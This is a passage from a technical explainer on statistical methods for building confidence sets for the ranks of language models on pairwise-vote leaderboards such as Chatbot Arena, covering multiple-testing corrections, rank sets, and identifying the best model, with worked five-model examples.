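Simultaneous intervals avoid the problem because if an interval contains the true gap and excludes zero, the true gap has the same sign as the estimate. Bonferroni, Tukey, the chi-squared region and the maximum statistic therefore guarantee the declared orders at the chosen confidence level without further correction, provided that each method uses a single critical value for all comparisons.

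Step-down procedures that test whether scores are equal lose this protection against reversed orders. After rejecting seven of ten equalities, Holm's procedure sets its next threshold as if only the remaining three could still produce an error. But the order could still be reversed in any of the seven rejected pairs, and the looser threshold doesn't account for this.

The remedy is to test orders directly. Each pair has two one-sided hypotheses, that A's score is at most B's and that B's is at most A's. Rejecting either one certifies a strict order, so a directional error counts as an ordinary false rejection. The example has 20 hypotheses. Certifying that A is above E removes the hypothesis that A's score is at most E's, but the hypothesis that E's is at most A's remains. After seven rejections, 13 hypotheses remain instead of three.

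| Pair | Two-sided p-value | Holm threshold, 10 equalities | One-sided p-value | Holm threshold, 20 one-sided hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–D | 0.0003 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| A–C | 0.0008 | 0.0125 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |
| C–D | 0.0108 | 0.0167 | 0.0054 | 0.0038 |
| A–B | 0.0229 | 0.0250 | 0.0114 | Not reached |
| B–C | 0.2747 | 0.0500 | 0.1374 | Not reached |

The table omits the five pairs with the largest gaps, which pass easily in both versions. The one-sided procedure stops at C–D and certifies the order of seven pairs, the same seven as Bonferroni.

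It is not fully known whether the two extra orders from the equality version are safe. According to Guo and Romano's review, Juliet Shaffer proved in 1980 that Holm's procedure on equalities also controls directional errors if the test statistics are independent and their distributions meet some further conditions. She also found that this control can fail for independent Cauchy variables, which have much heavier tails than normal ones. Her theorem doesn't cover gaps between Bradley-Terry scores, because they are close to normal but not independent. Al Mohamad and colleagues add that no one has proved directional control for step-down versions of Tukey's method, although some statisticians believe it holds.

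The one-sided version needs no such assumption. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) confirms that Holm's procedure on all the one-sided p-values is valid under any dependence, but it gains very little over Bonferroni. According to Guo and Romano, Bauer and colleagues showed in 1986 that only a slight improvement on Bonferroni is possible without assumptions about the distribution. In the simulations of Bazylik and colleagues, Holm and Bonferroni gave almost identical rank sets.

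Controlling the familywise error rate for tests of equality does not guarantee control of directional errors, in which a test correctly rejects equality but gets the sign of the difference wrong. In fixed-sequence testing, the analyst orders the hypotheses in advance, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one not rejected. This controls the usual familywise error rate under any dependence between the tests, but Grandhi, Guo and Romano (2016) show in *Control of Directional Errors in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing* that the error rate can far exceed 5% when directional errors are also counted.

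Al Mohamad and colleagues built a step-down version of Tukey's method that does protect against declaring the wrong order. It tests one-sided hypotheses and, after each round, recomputes the maximum statistic over all hypotheses not yet rejected, including the opposite hypothesis for each pair already ordered. Their proof of familywise error control relies on two facts. The critical value never rises as rejections accumulate, and if the procedure had rejected every false hypothesis and no true one, the chance of a false rejection at the next step would be at most 5%. Reusing the same random draws in every round keeps simulation noise from raising the critical value.

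In the five-model example, the first round establishes the order of seven pairs using a critical value of 2.728. The second-round critical value is about 2.59, or 28.5 points, so the 28-point gap between C and D falls just short. The gains are also small in larger tests. In a simulation with 50 institutions, the step-down version resolved 79.7% of pairs and Tukey's method 79.1%. For Dutch hospitals compared by their choice of surgical procedure, the figures were 14.9% and 14.7%.

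A slightly smaller correction is enough if, as Tukey held, exact ties never occur. Exactly one of the two one-sided hypotheses for each pair is then true, so ten of the 20 are true, and the Bonferroni threshold for each test rises from 0.05/20 to 0.05/10. The critical value falls to 2.576 and the gap needed falls to 28.3 points, which is still too large to resolve C–D. Guo and Romano point out that the guarantee then no longer covers every false claim about models that are exactly tied.

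### Closed testing and logical links between pairs

Closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976, is the general principle behind step-down methods. It tests every combination of the original hypotheses, each at the 5% level, and rejects an individual hypothesis only if it rejects every combination that includes it. Rejecting any true hypothesis therefore requires rejecting the combination of all the true hypotheses, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. Holm's procedure is a shortcut for closed testing in which each combination gets a Bonferroni test.

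The ten equalities can be combined in 1,023 ways, but many of these combinations are equivalent. For example, A = B and B = C together imply A = C, so adding A = C changes nothing. Each distinct combination corresponds to one way of dividing the five models into tied groups, and there are 51 such divisions with at least one tie.

Shaffer used these logical links in 1986 to relax the thresholds in Holm's procedure. If any two of the five models differ, at most six pairs can be equal, which happens when four models are equal and the fifth differs. The second-smallest p-value is therefore compared with 0.05/6 instead of Holm's 0.05/9.

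Taking into account which equalities have already been rejected can raise the threshold further. In the example, the procedure rejects A = C before it tests C = D. A = B and B = C then cannot both be true, so at most two of the three remaining equalities hold, and the threshold for C = D rises from 0.05/3 to 0.05/2. The procedure still rejects nine equalities, but if the p-value for C = D had been 0.02, Shaffer's rule would have rejected it where Holm's would not.

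One-sided hypotheses are logically linked in a similar way. Once the analyst has certified that A is above C, "A is at most B" and "B is at most C" cannot both be true. At most 12 of the 13 remaining hypotheses can therefore be true, so the gap needed to certify the order of C and D falls from 29.3 to 29.0 points. The C–D gap is only 28 points, so the number of certified orders stays at seven.

Closed tests of equalities have the same limitation in their directional guarantee as Holm's procedure. *Simultaneous directional inference* develops a directional form of closed testing, but this form requires independent test statistics.

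### Benjamini-Hochberg and dependent gaps

For very large families of tests, Liu, Leung and Shao consider familywise control too conservative to be useful and turn to the false discovery rate. The standard method for controlling this rate is the 1995 Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. In the example, the ninth-smallest p-value is 0.023 and its threshold is 0.045, so the procedure rejects nine equalities, as many as with no correction.

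If the procedure made nine claims every time, a false discovery rate of 5% would allow an average of 0.45 false claims per repetition. The chance of at least one false claim could then be as high as 45%, so these nine orders cannot support a 95% confidence statement about all the ranks.

The original guarantee assumes independent p-values. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it in 2001 to a form of positive dependence, but Liu, Leung and Shao note that comparisons between pairs of means do not satisfy that condition. A version for arbitrary dependence divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of gaps. For ten gaps the divisor is 2.9, and the procedure rejects eight equalities but no longer rejects equality for A–B. For the 90,951 gaps on Arena's board, the divisor is about 12.

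Two-sided tests of correlated normal variables can need this adjustment, although many statisticians believed for about 20 years that they did not. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, showed this with a counterexample from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, 96% of the null hypotheses are true and one shared random factor affects all the test statistics. Some values of the factor make false rejections more likely and also raise the total number of rejections, which loosens the threshold. At a nominal level of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%.

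Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found larger excesses. For two-sided tests, the worst-case false discovery rate is at least 1.36% at a nominal 1% and at least 6.3% at a nominal 5%. The ratio of this worst-case rate to the nominal level q grows without limit as q shrinks. But Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper bound of order q log(1/q), so a small enough q still makes the false discovery rate as small as desired.

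These are worst cases over all possible correlations, but the correlations between score gaps have a particular structure. If all models are equal, every claimed difference is false, and the false discovery rate is the chance that Benjamini-Hochberg rejects anything. This happens exactly when the Simes test rejects, which is a single test, based on all the p-values, of whether every hypothesis is true. In *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, Zhang (2026) proved that the Simes test at the 5% level is valid for three two-sided Gaussian tests, whatever their correlations. Three equal models have three gaps, so the result covers them. For more tests, Zhang proved validity at sufficiently small levels but did not find how small they must be.

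Liu, Leung and Shao studied pairwise comparisons directly, for the averages of many independent groups. They proved that when Benjamini-Hochberg runs at level α and the analyst then declares the observed orders, the expected share of wrong declarations is in the limit at most

(α/2)(1 + q₀/q),

where q is the number of pairs and q₀ the number of exact ties. With no exact ties, a nominal 5% gives at most 2.5%, because a rejected near-tie still has about an even chance of the right order. This confirms a conjecture that Williams, Jones and Tukey had made in 1999 from simulations.

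The theorem requires groups of roughly similar size and at least one very large gap. With 100 equally precise averages, that gap would have to be about 17 standard errors, which a leaderboard with both strong and weak models easily reaches. The other conditions are harder to meet because Bradley-Terry scores come from one joint fit instead of separate groups, and the number of battles can vary widely between models. The theorem makes it plausible that Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for a large leaderboard with fairly even battle counts, but does not prove it.

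### False discovery control for language models

A false discovery guarantee suits screening, where an analyst wants a list of promising findings and can accept a few mistakes. The 2026 version of *BONuS* (Li, Yang and colleagues) used it to find language models whose performance depends on the language of the prompt. The paper fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 1,669,057 Chatbot Arena comparisons of 128 models, with extra terms for German, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. For each model, it tested whether all five language terms were zero. The family therefore had 128 hypotheses, instead of the 8,128 needed to test the gap between every pair of models.

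Their method creates artificial test statistics for which the null hypothesis is true and mixes them with the real ones. The number of artificial statistics in a rejection region gives an estimate of how many real ones in it are false discoveries. The analyst shrinks the region until the estimated share of false discoveries falls below the target. Inside the region, the labels that distinguish real from artificial statistics stay hidden, so the analyst can study the pooled data and adjust the test to the patterns in it. At every target level, this method found more models with language effects than Benjamini-Hochberg with a standard chi-squared test. Its exact guarantee assumes independent statistics, but statistics from one joint fit are only approximately independent.

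Other work applies false discovery control to the ranking itself. Liu, Fang and Lu (2021), in *Lagrangian Inference for Ranking Problems*, control the false discovery rate when inferring which items are near the top under the Bradley-Terry model. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) divides competitors into ordered blocks and declares an order only between blocks. It chooses the blocks so that the declared orders' average posterior probability of being wrong stays below a target. This still allows some of the declared orders to be wrong, even if most are right.

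## From gap intervals to confidence sets for ranks

If the interval for the gap between A and C lies entirely above zero, we conclude that A is ahead of C, so C cannot be first. Counting the models that are placed above and below each model in this way gives a confidence set for its rank, a range that contains the true rank with a stated probability.

### Counting certified orders

Take a board of K models. For model i, let aᵢ be the number of models certified above it and bᵢ the number certified below it. The ends of its rank set are

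best rank = 1 + aᵢ,

worst rank = K − bᵢ.

Suppose every gap interval contains its true gap. An interval that excludes zero then has the same sign as the true gap, so every certified order is correct. At least aᵢ models are therefore truly better than model i and at least bᵢ are truly worse, so its true rank is between 1 + aᵢ and K − bᵢ. This argument covers all the models at once, so if the gap intervals are all correct with probability 95%, the rank sets are all correct with at least that probability. Sargent and colleagues rely on the same implication for language models, and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same counting to benchmark scores.

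The proof also holds when true scores are tied. If B and C were tied for second place, one could give both rank 2, both rank 3, or one of each. Bazylik and colleagues point out that the sets cover every reasonable convention of this kind, because a correct set for B would have to contain both 2 and 3.

In the five-model example, Tukey's method requires a gap of 30.0 Elo points and certifies seven of the ten pairs.

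| Model | Certified above it | Certified below it | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | C, D, E | 1–2 |
| B | None | D, E | 1–3 |
| C | A | E | 2–4 |
| D | A, B | E | 3–4 |
| E | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

Each unresolved pair widens two confidence sets by one rank each, so the three unresolved pairs here (A–B, B–C and C–D) account for all six ranks of extra width in the table. Al Mohamad and colleagues convert the total width into a single figure, rankability, which equals the share of certified pairs. In the example, rankability is 70%. It is also a lower confidence bound, which means that, with 95% confidence, at least 70% of the pairs have different true scores.

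Rankability can be close to zero even with a lot of data. When Al Mohamad and colleagues ranked 61 Dutch hospitals by deaths within 30 days of abdominal aneurysm surgery, rankability was about 0.2%, and nearly every hospital's confidence set ran from first place to last.

### What the ranges leave out

The certified orders form a partial order, in which some pairs of models remain unordered. In the diagram, a model is certified above every model reachable from it by following lines downward.

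```
A       B
| \     |
|   \   |
|     \ |
C       D
  \   /
    E
```

The rank sets contain less information than the diagram. A is certified ahead of C, but A's set is 1–2 and C's is 2–4, so a reader who sees only the sets cannot rule out that A and C are tied for second behind B. The sets for B and D also share a rank, although B is certified ahead of D.

Rank sets can lose more information when the list of models is long. The sets for A and C share one rank because one model, B, is certified neither below A nor above C. If there were 20 such models, the two sets would share 20 ranks and would no longer rule out that C was ahead of A. A leaderboard can avoid this loss by publishing the certified pairs along with the rank sets.

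Rank sets also omit the distances between scores. A's set includes rank 2 because the interval for its lead over B runs from −5 to 55 points. If B is ahead, its lead is at most 5 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.7% against A. A's set would still be 1–2 if B's lead could be as large as 50 points.

### Sets for one model and sets for the whole list

The sets in the table are simultaneous, so with probability 95% all five contain the true ranks. Someone who has already decided to use D and wants to know only where D ranks can use a marginal rank set instead. This set has to be correct for just one model, so its family contains only the gaps between D and the other models.

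For D, that means four gaps instead of ten, which lowers the critical value from 2.73 to 2.44 standard errors and the required gap to 26.8 points. C's 28-point lead over D is now large enough. With A, B and C certified above D and E certified below it, D's confidence set shrinks from ranks 3–4 to rank 4 alone.

| Model | Simultaneous set | Marginal set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| B | 1–3 | 1–3 |
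| C | 2–4 | 2–3 |
| D | 3–4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

The 95% guarantee applies to each set in the last column separately, not to the whole column. If all five models were equally strong, at least one of the marginal sets would be wrong in about 10% of repetitions. This error rate rises with the number of models. For 100 models under an even schedule, the critical value is about 3.3 for a marginal set and 4.3 for simultaneous sets. If those 100 models were equally strong, at least one of the marginal sets would be wrong in about 70% of repetitions.

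The marginal guarantee also requires choosing the model before seeing the results. It applies to D, but not to "whichever model finished fourth".

In the example, the marginal sets match the rank spreads from Arena's overlap rule with the average score fixed. Score intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 27.2 points, close to the 26.8 that the marginal sets require. This agreement depends on the number of models. With 100 models, the overlap rule requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, while even a marginal set requires 3.3.

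Avelar Menendez and colleagues build both kinds of set for language models and choose the family of gaps to suit the question. These guarantees hold for a single look at the data, while *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs sets that remain valid at every look.

### Why coverage usually exceeds 95%

Al Mohamad and colleagues prove that, for independent normal estimates, rank sets from Tukey's method have joint coverage of exactly 95% when all the true values are equal. Otherwise, coverage is usually higher.

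One reason is that a gap interval can miss the true gap without producing a false order. The interval for A's lead over E runs from 93 to 153 points. If the true lead were 80 points, the interval would be wrong, but A would still be ahead of E, so the error would not make any rank set wrong.

A rank set may still be correct when a certified order is false. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, E and D is wrongly certified above C. C's best possible rank would change from 2 to 3, so its set would still contain its true rank of 3. D's set would shrink to rank 3 and miss its true rank of 4. On a list of ten nearly equal models, most sets extend past the model's true rank in both directions. A single false order then makes a set wrong only if it places some model above the true best or below the true worst.

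If exact ties are impossible, an analyst can use this spare coverage to narrow the rank sets. Al Mohamad and colleagues run Tukey's method at a looser error rate, chosen so that the rank sets have the intended coverage in the worst case. For 95% coverage, that rate is 15.8% for 10 items and 54.5% for 100. In a simulation with 10 items and a target of 90%, this reduced the average width of the sets from 81% to 73% of the maximum, and every set still contained its item's true rank in 98.9% of repetitions.

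The orders behind the narrower sets lose their guarantee. Among 100 nearly equal models, testing at the looser rate would certify at least one order in about 55% of repetitions, and each of those orders would have roughly an even chance of being backwards. A leaderboard could print the narrower rank sets, but it should leave out the certified pairs. The claim that near-equality is the worst case for the adjustment also rests on simulations. When the standard errors differ, the worst case also depends on which items have the large ones, and Al Mohamad and colleagues identified the worst arrangement by inspecting cases with 10 items.

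### Why bootstrapping the ranks fails

Computing intervals directly from resampled ranks is simpler but fails when models are tied or nearly tied. This method repeatedly resamples the votes, refits the scores, sorts the models and records each model's rank. The middle 95% of a model's recorded ranks forms its interval.

Resampling treats the fitted scores as the true scores, but fitted scores are more spread out because they include sampling error. Suppose all five models in the example are equally strong. Their fitted scores would typically lie about 9, 4, 0, −4 and −9 points from the average. Resampling adds new errors to these values, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the model at −9 comes first in only about 1.4% of resamples. Its 95% interval therefore excludes rank 1, even though its true rank is 1 under the definition in which tied models share the best rank. If the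 five models instead differed by tiny amounts, the model with the lowest fitted score would be the true best about one time in five.

Resampling works for gaps because a small change in the true scores changes the gaps only slightly, whereas the same change can move a rank by several places.

Zhang and colleagues (2014) proposed a method designed to make bootstrapped rank intervals simultaneous. It widens the individual intervals until, according to the resamples, they all contain the estimated ranks with the intended probability. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested it on 10 items, each with a standard error of 1, using 100 simulated datasets per setting and a target coverage of 95%.

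| Range of the ten true values | Joint coverage, rank bootstrap | Joint coverage, Tukey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 37% | 100% |
| 0 to 1 | 54% | 99% |
| 0 to 7 | 84% | 100% |
| 0 to 15 | 90% | 100% |

With more items, the bootstrap did far worse. In a second set of simulations, Al Mohamad and colleagues drew the true values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation half as large as the standard error. At a target of 90%, the bootstrap sets were all correct in 46.8% of 1,000 repetitions with 10 items, in 2.7% with 30 items, and in none with 50. The bootstrap intervals were much shorter than Tukey's, so someone who did not know their coverage might prefer them.

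A stricter error rate can correct the bootstrap's coverage for short lists. To reach 95% coverage in the worst case, the error rate must be set to 0.065% for 10 items. For 50 items, it must be below 0.0005%, and estimating such rare events takes at least a million resamples. When both methods were adjusted to the same worst-case coverage, they gave sets of almost the same width, so the bootstrap's apparent precision came from its low coverage.

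### Sets from any covariance matrix

In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) developed the counting construction for many kinds of estimates. They ranked US commuting zones, which are local labour markets, by how much children's incomes depend on their parents'. The rank sets were small for the 50 most populous zones, but much less informative when the ranking included all zones or used smaller areas such as counties.

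The R package that implements the method takes the estimates and their covariance matrix as inputs. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes how the package simulates the maximum statistic, over one item's gaps for a marginal set and over all gaps for simultaneous sets. The estimates must be close to jointly normal, but they may be correlated and have unequal standard errors. In large samples, the coverage guarantee holds even for the least favourable true values, including near-ties, where the rank bootstrap fails. A stepwise version can shorten the sets, but it must also control directional errors.

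Bradley-Terry scores suit this method because fitting the model gives their full covariance matrix. The theory assumes that this matrix is invertible, but for anchored scores it is not. Adding the same positive number to every entry of H† makes it invertible without changing the variance of any gap.

An older R package, ICRanks, implements the methods of Al Mohamad and colleagues. It produces only simultaneous sets and assumes independent normal estimates. Quasi-variances can be used to handle correlated estimates. In the balanced example, entering the five scores with quasi standard errors of 7.8 points reproduces the sets above exactly. With the newcomer F on the list, the sets would only be approximate.

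For small counts, Bazylik and colleagues recommend exact binomial tests, which avoid the normal approximation. Each test compares two political parties using only the people who chose one of them, and Holm's procedure corrects for the number of tests. In the 2019 Australian Election Survey, the marginal confidence set for the Green Party's rank in Greater Melbourne contained only rank 4, while two bootstrap versions gave ranks 3 to 7.

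The same idea works using only the direct battles between two models, but this discards the indirect evidence. In the example, exact tests on each pair's own 400 battles would certify five pairs instead of seven. The rank sets would widen to 1–3 for A, 1–4 for B and C, and 2–4 for D, while E would stay at 5.

Testing each pair separately can also place A above B and B above C without placing A above C. The analyst can then add the missing order without raising the chance of making at least one error, because A must be above C whenever the other two orders are true. Gap intervals from one joint fit with a single critical value never need this step, since the standard error of the gap between A and C is at most the sum of the standard errors of the other two gaps.

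### Testing whole orderings

Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues (2018), in *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle*, test complete orderings instead of pairs, each at the 5% level with a likelihood-ratio test. Three items have 13 possible orderings: six with no ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three tied. Exactly one ordering is true, and the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%, so no further correction is necessary. An item's rank set contains every rank it has in any ordering that the test does not reject.

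This approach can combine several small differences that are each too weak to establish the order of a pair. In simulations, it did better than Tukey's method when the items were close together or the data were noisy, and worse in some other settings. The main obstacle is computation, since five items have 541 possible orderings, counting ties, and ten have about 102 million. Shortcuts make the calculation feasible for about 50 items, and a faster approximation gives upper and lower limits on the result. The tests assume independent normal estimates, so the method does not apply directly to Bradley-Terry scores from an uneven schedule.

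### Methods for long lists of models

The methods so far mostly assume a fixed list of models and a growing number of votes. Gao and colleagues allow the list itself to grow, and use their result on normal errors to build a rank interval for one model chosen in advance. The model's own score gets an ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side. The scores of the other n − 1 models get wider intervals, with a critical value slightly above

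√(2 log n),

so that all of them are correct with a probability close to 1. Counting the intervals that lie entirely above and entirely below the chosen model's interval then gives its rank set.

This rule resembles Arena's overlap rule but adjusts for the number of models. For 427 models, √(2 log n) is about 3.5, so two equally well-measured scores must differ by about 3.8 standard errors of their gap before their intervals separate. The maximum statistic for one model's 426 gaps would require about 3.6, so the simpler rule is only slightly stricter here. For five models, √(2 log n) is 1.8, less than the ordinary 1.96, because the formula is designed for long lists. The guarantee also requires the conditions of the underlying theorem on normal errors.

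*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2022) replaces these separate intervals with one maximum statistic over the gaps. Its model covers choices among any fixed number of items; with two items, it is the Bradley-Terry model. Unlike Gao and colleagues' rule, the method can give simultaneous confidence sets for several chosen models or for the whole list.

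They find the critical value with a multiplier bootstrap, which does not refit the model. For pairwise battles, it works as follows:

1. Arrange the data in L rounds, with one battle in each round for every pair that meets.
2. For each model and round, subtract the expected number of wins from the actual number and divide by the model's total weight per round. This is approximately the round's contribution to the error in the model's score.
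3. Draw one standard normal number for each round and multiply every model's contribution in that round by it.
4. Average over the rounds, standardise the resulting gap errors and record the largest.
5. Repeat with new random numbers and take the 95th percentile.

Because all the models in a round share the same random number, the procedure preserves the correlations between their errors. The number of gaps can be much larger than the number of rounds, but L must grow faster than some power of log n. This is a much weaker requirement than that of an earlier method by Liu and colleagues, which needs L to grow faster than n², but it still excludes schedules with one battle per pair. The theory also assumes that every pair that meets has the same number of battles, which is rarely true of real leaderboards. It approximates the variance of each gap as 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, which can fail for newcomers.

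Fan and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations with 60 items, whose true scores were evenly spaced over 2 units of log-odds. Each comparison involved three items, and each triple selected for comparison was compared 80 times. The table shows results for the item with true rank 10, averaged over 500 repetitions. Width is the worst rank minus the best.

| Share of triples compared | All gap intervals correct, Fan et al. | Rank set correct, both methods | Width, Fan et al. | Width, Gao et al. |
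|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 100% | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 94.0% | 100% | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 15% | 95.0% | 100% | 2.9 | 5.5 |

The gap intervals had almost exactly the intended coverage, while the rank set always contained the true rank. This is consistent with the earlier explanation of why the rank set's coverage exceeds the intended level.

The difference in width probably overstates the advantage of the multiplier bootstrap. Gao and colleagues multiply √(2 log n) by 1 + c₀, where c₀ can be any small positive constant. Fan and colleagues set c₀ to 1 in the version of their method that borrows this scaling. If they also used 1 for Gao and colleagues' interval, as the widths suggest, that choice doubled the margins for the other 59 items. With c₀ near zero, the gap required would have been less than 10% larger than under Fan and colleagues' method.

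### Sets from win rates

The rank sets above describe the order of Bradley-Terry scores. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, instead rank models by win rate, the probability that people prefer a model's answer to that of another model picked at random from the list. A win rate has a clear meaning even when preferences are cyclic, but it depends on which other models are on the list. In their definition, a tie counts as a win for neither model, so a model that often ties gets a lower win rate.

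When every pair of models has the same number of battles and no ties, win rates and Bradley-Terry scores give the same ranking, because the fit depends only on each model's total wins. The two rankings can differ when some pairs have more battles than others. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by comparing every pair equally often.

Their method combines many judgements by an AI judge with a small number by people. It first estimates the win rates from the AI judgements, then corrects them using the difference between the AI's and people's preferences on the battles that both have judged. The result is valid in large samples even if the AI judge is biased, although a poor judge makes the estimates less precise.

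The estimated win rates and their covariance matrix define an ellipsoid that contains all K true win rates together with probability 95%. For each pair of models, the method checks whether the ellipsoid touches the plane on which their win rates are equal. If it does not, the whole ellipsoid lies on one side and the order is certified. Algebraically, this happens when the difference between the two estimates exceeds

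√(χ²) standard errors of the difference,

where χ² is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. Counting certified orders then gives the rank sets as before.

Like the chi-squared region for scores, the ellipsoid has a high critical value, 4.59 for the 12 models that Chatzi and colleagues ranked. Tukey's critical value for 12 equally precise estimates is 3.27, so the ellipsoid's intervals are about 40% wider. The maximum statistic, computed from the same covariance matrix, would give shorter rank sets with the same joint guarantee.

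Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 6,336 comparisons and ran the method with the human votes for a small share of them (990 in the main experiment). The true ranks were unknown, so they used sets based on all 6,336 human votes as the reference.

Rank sets from AI judgements alone were narrow but often wrong. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most frequently included rank differed from the reference for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding the 990 human votes reduced this to 3 models. The combined sets also balanced width and agreement with the reference better than sets from the human votes alone when the judge was GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, but not when it was GPT-3.5.

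The sets from GPT-4 alone had the same formal guarantee as the others, but for the ranking GPT-4 would produce with unlimited judgements, which differs from people's preferences. Win rates also require many more comparisons on a long list, because every pair of models needs enough battles of its own. Chatzi and colleagues kept only models with at least 96 comparisons against each of the others, which left 12 of the original 20.

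## Which model is best, and which are in the top k

Someone who will use only one model needs to know only which is best. Answering that takes fewer comparisons than a full ranking, so it needs a smaller correction. In the five-model example, the simultaneous rank sets allow either A or B to be first, but a method for identifying just the best model leaves only A as a candidate.

### A set that contains the best model

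Subset selection, which Shanti Gupta developed in the 1950s and 1960s, produces a list of models that contains the true best one with a stated probability, such as 95%. When every gap has the same standard error, the rule keeps each model whose fitted score is within a fixed number d of standard errors of the leader's.

The rule fails only if it drops the true best model, which happens when another model's fitted score is more than d standard errors higher. The other model's true score is no higher, so the whole difference must come from sampling error. Only errors in the K − 1 gaps between the best model and the others can cause this failure, and only when they favor the other model. The critical value d must therefore exceed the largest of these K − 1 one-sided errors in 95% of repetitions.

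Dunnett's *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* (1955) tabulated this value for experiments that compare several drugs with one standard. It is 2.16 for four comparisons and a large sample, while Tukey's method for all ten gaps needs 2.73. In the example, 2.16 standard errors equal 23.7 Elo points. B is 25 points behind A, so it drops out along with C, D and E, leaving only A in the 95% set for the best model.

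The saving grows with the number of models. For 100 equally well-measured models, d is about 3.0, compared with 4.3 for all pairs.

When some models have more battles than others, each model needs its own critical value. The simulation used for the maximum statistic can supply these values if each draw records a separate maximum for each model i instead of one maximum over all pairs. This is the largest number of standard errors by which another model's error exceeds i's, where the standard error is that of the gap between the two models' scores. The 95th percentile of model i's maxima is its critical value dᵢ. The set contains every model i except those for which another model's fitted score is more than dᵢ of these standard errors higher.

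A newcomer with few votes is hard to exclude. For example, newcomer F has been compared only with A. Its critical value is about 2.0 and its gap to A has a standard error of 17.4 points, so it must trail A by about 35 points to be excluded.

The procedure tests K hypotheses of the form "model i is best" without correcting across them. De Heide (2026) explains in *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* that if there is a single best model, exactly one of these hypotheses is true, so only one test can make a false rejection. Each test still needs a correction for its K − 1 comparisons, because any of the K − 1 rivals could wrongly eliminate the best model. The tests of whole orderings rely on the same partitioning principle.

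### Multiple comparisons with the best

Subset selection does not indicate how far behind the excluded models are. Multiple comparisons with the best, a method due to Jason Hsu, gives an interval for each model's distance from its strongest rival,

sᵢ − (the highest score among the other models).

This distance is positive for the best model and negative for every other model, unless two models tie for first place. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"* (Hsu, 1981) derived upper limits for how far each candidate lies behind the best. *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best* (Hsu, 1984) gave two-sided intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true values at once.

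With equal standard errors, each interval starts as the estimated distance plus or minus d standard errors. If the interval excludes zero, the method stretches it until one end is zero.

| Model | Estimated distance from strongest rival | 95% simultaneous interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 to 49 |
| B | −25 | −49 to 0 |
| C | −37 | −61 to 0 |
| D | −65 | −89 to 0 |
| E | −123 | −147 to 0 |

If a model's interval starts at zero, no other model is better, and if it ends at zero, the model has no lead over its strongest rival. Subset selection keeps the models whose upper limits are above zero. The method can keep the small one-sided critical value because it never gives a positive lower limit for a lead. It can therefore establish that A is at least as good as every other model, but not that A leads by any particular number of points.

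### Why both answers are valid

The simultaneous rank sets give B a range of 1 to 3, while subset selection rules B out as the best model. These results do not contradict each other. B's range includes 1 only because a method that must cover every model's rank at once is too strict to exclude it. Subset selection uses its whole 5% error allowance to determine which models could be best, so it provides no guarantee about second place or below.

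Each guarantee applies only if the analyst chooses the method before seeing the data. If the analyst computes both results and reports the more decisive one, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%, even though each method is wrong at most 5% of the time. The same problem arises if the analyst looks for the best model, then for the worst, and reports only the clear result.

An analyst who wants both results can run each method at the 2.5% level. The one-sided critical value then rises to about 2.44, or 27 points, and B stays in the set.

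### Testing the leader against the runner-up

A still narrower question is whether the model in first place is truly the best. Hung and Fithian (2016) proved in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* that, under certain conditions, an ordinary two-sided test between the leader and the runner-up is enough to check this, with no correction for the number of competitors. One of their examples is a round-robin tournament under the Bradley-Terry model.

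This result holds even though the two models are chosen after seeing the scores. When more models are equally strong, a large lead is less likely because the runner-up also benefits from luck. If two models are tied far ahead of the rest, the test at the 5% level produces a false winner 5% of the time. If all five models in the example were tied, it would do so only about 0.4% of the time. The test must be two-sided because either of two tied models could have finished first.

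In the example, A leads by 25 points, more than the required 21.5, so the test confirms that A is best. The lower end of the ordinary interval for the gap, about 3 points, is also a valid 95% lower limit for A's lead over its strongest rival. With 100 models, the test still requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors, while subset selection requires 3.0 to exclude the runner-up.

The same reasoning applies to lower places. After confirming first place, the analyst compares second with third, then third with fourth, and stops at the first gap that is not significant. The chance of any false claim is at most 5%. In the example, B is only 12 points ahead of C, so the procedure stops after confirming A.

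When the test fails, it gives no list of possible winners, so subset selection is more useful for close contests. Hung and Fithian's theorem also requires a symmetric design, such as an equal number of battles for every pair. Public leaderboards rarely meet this condition.

### Certifying the top k

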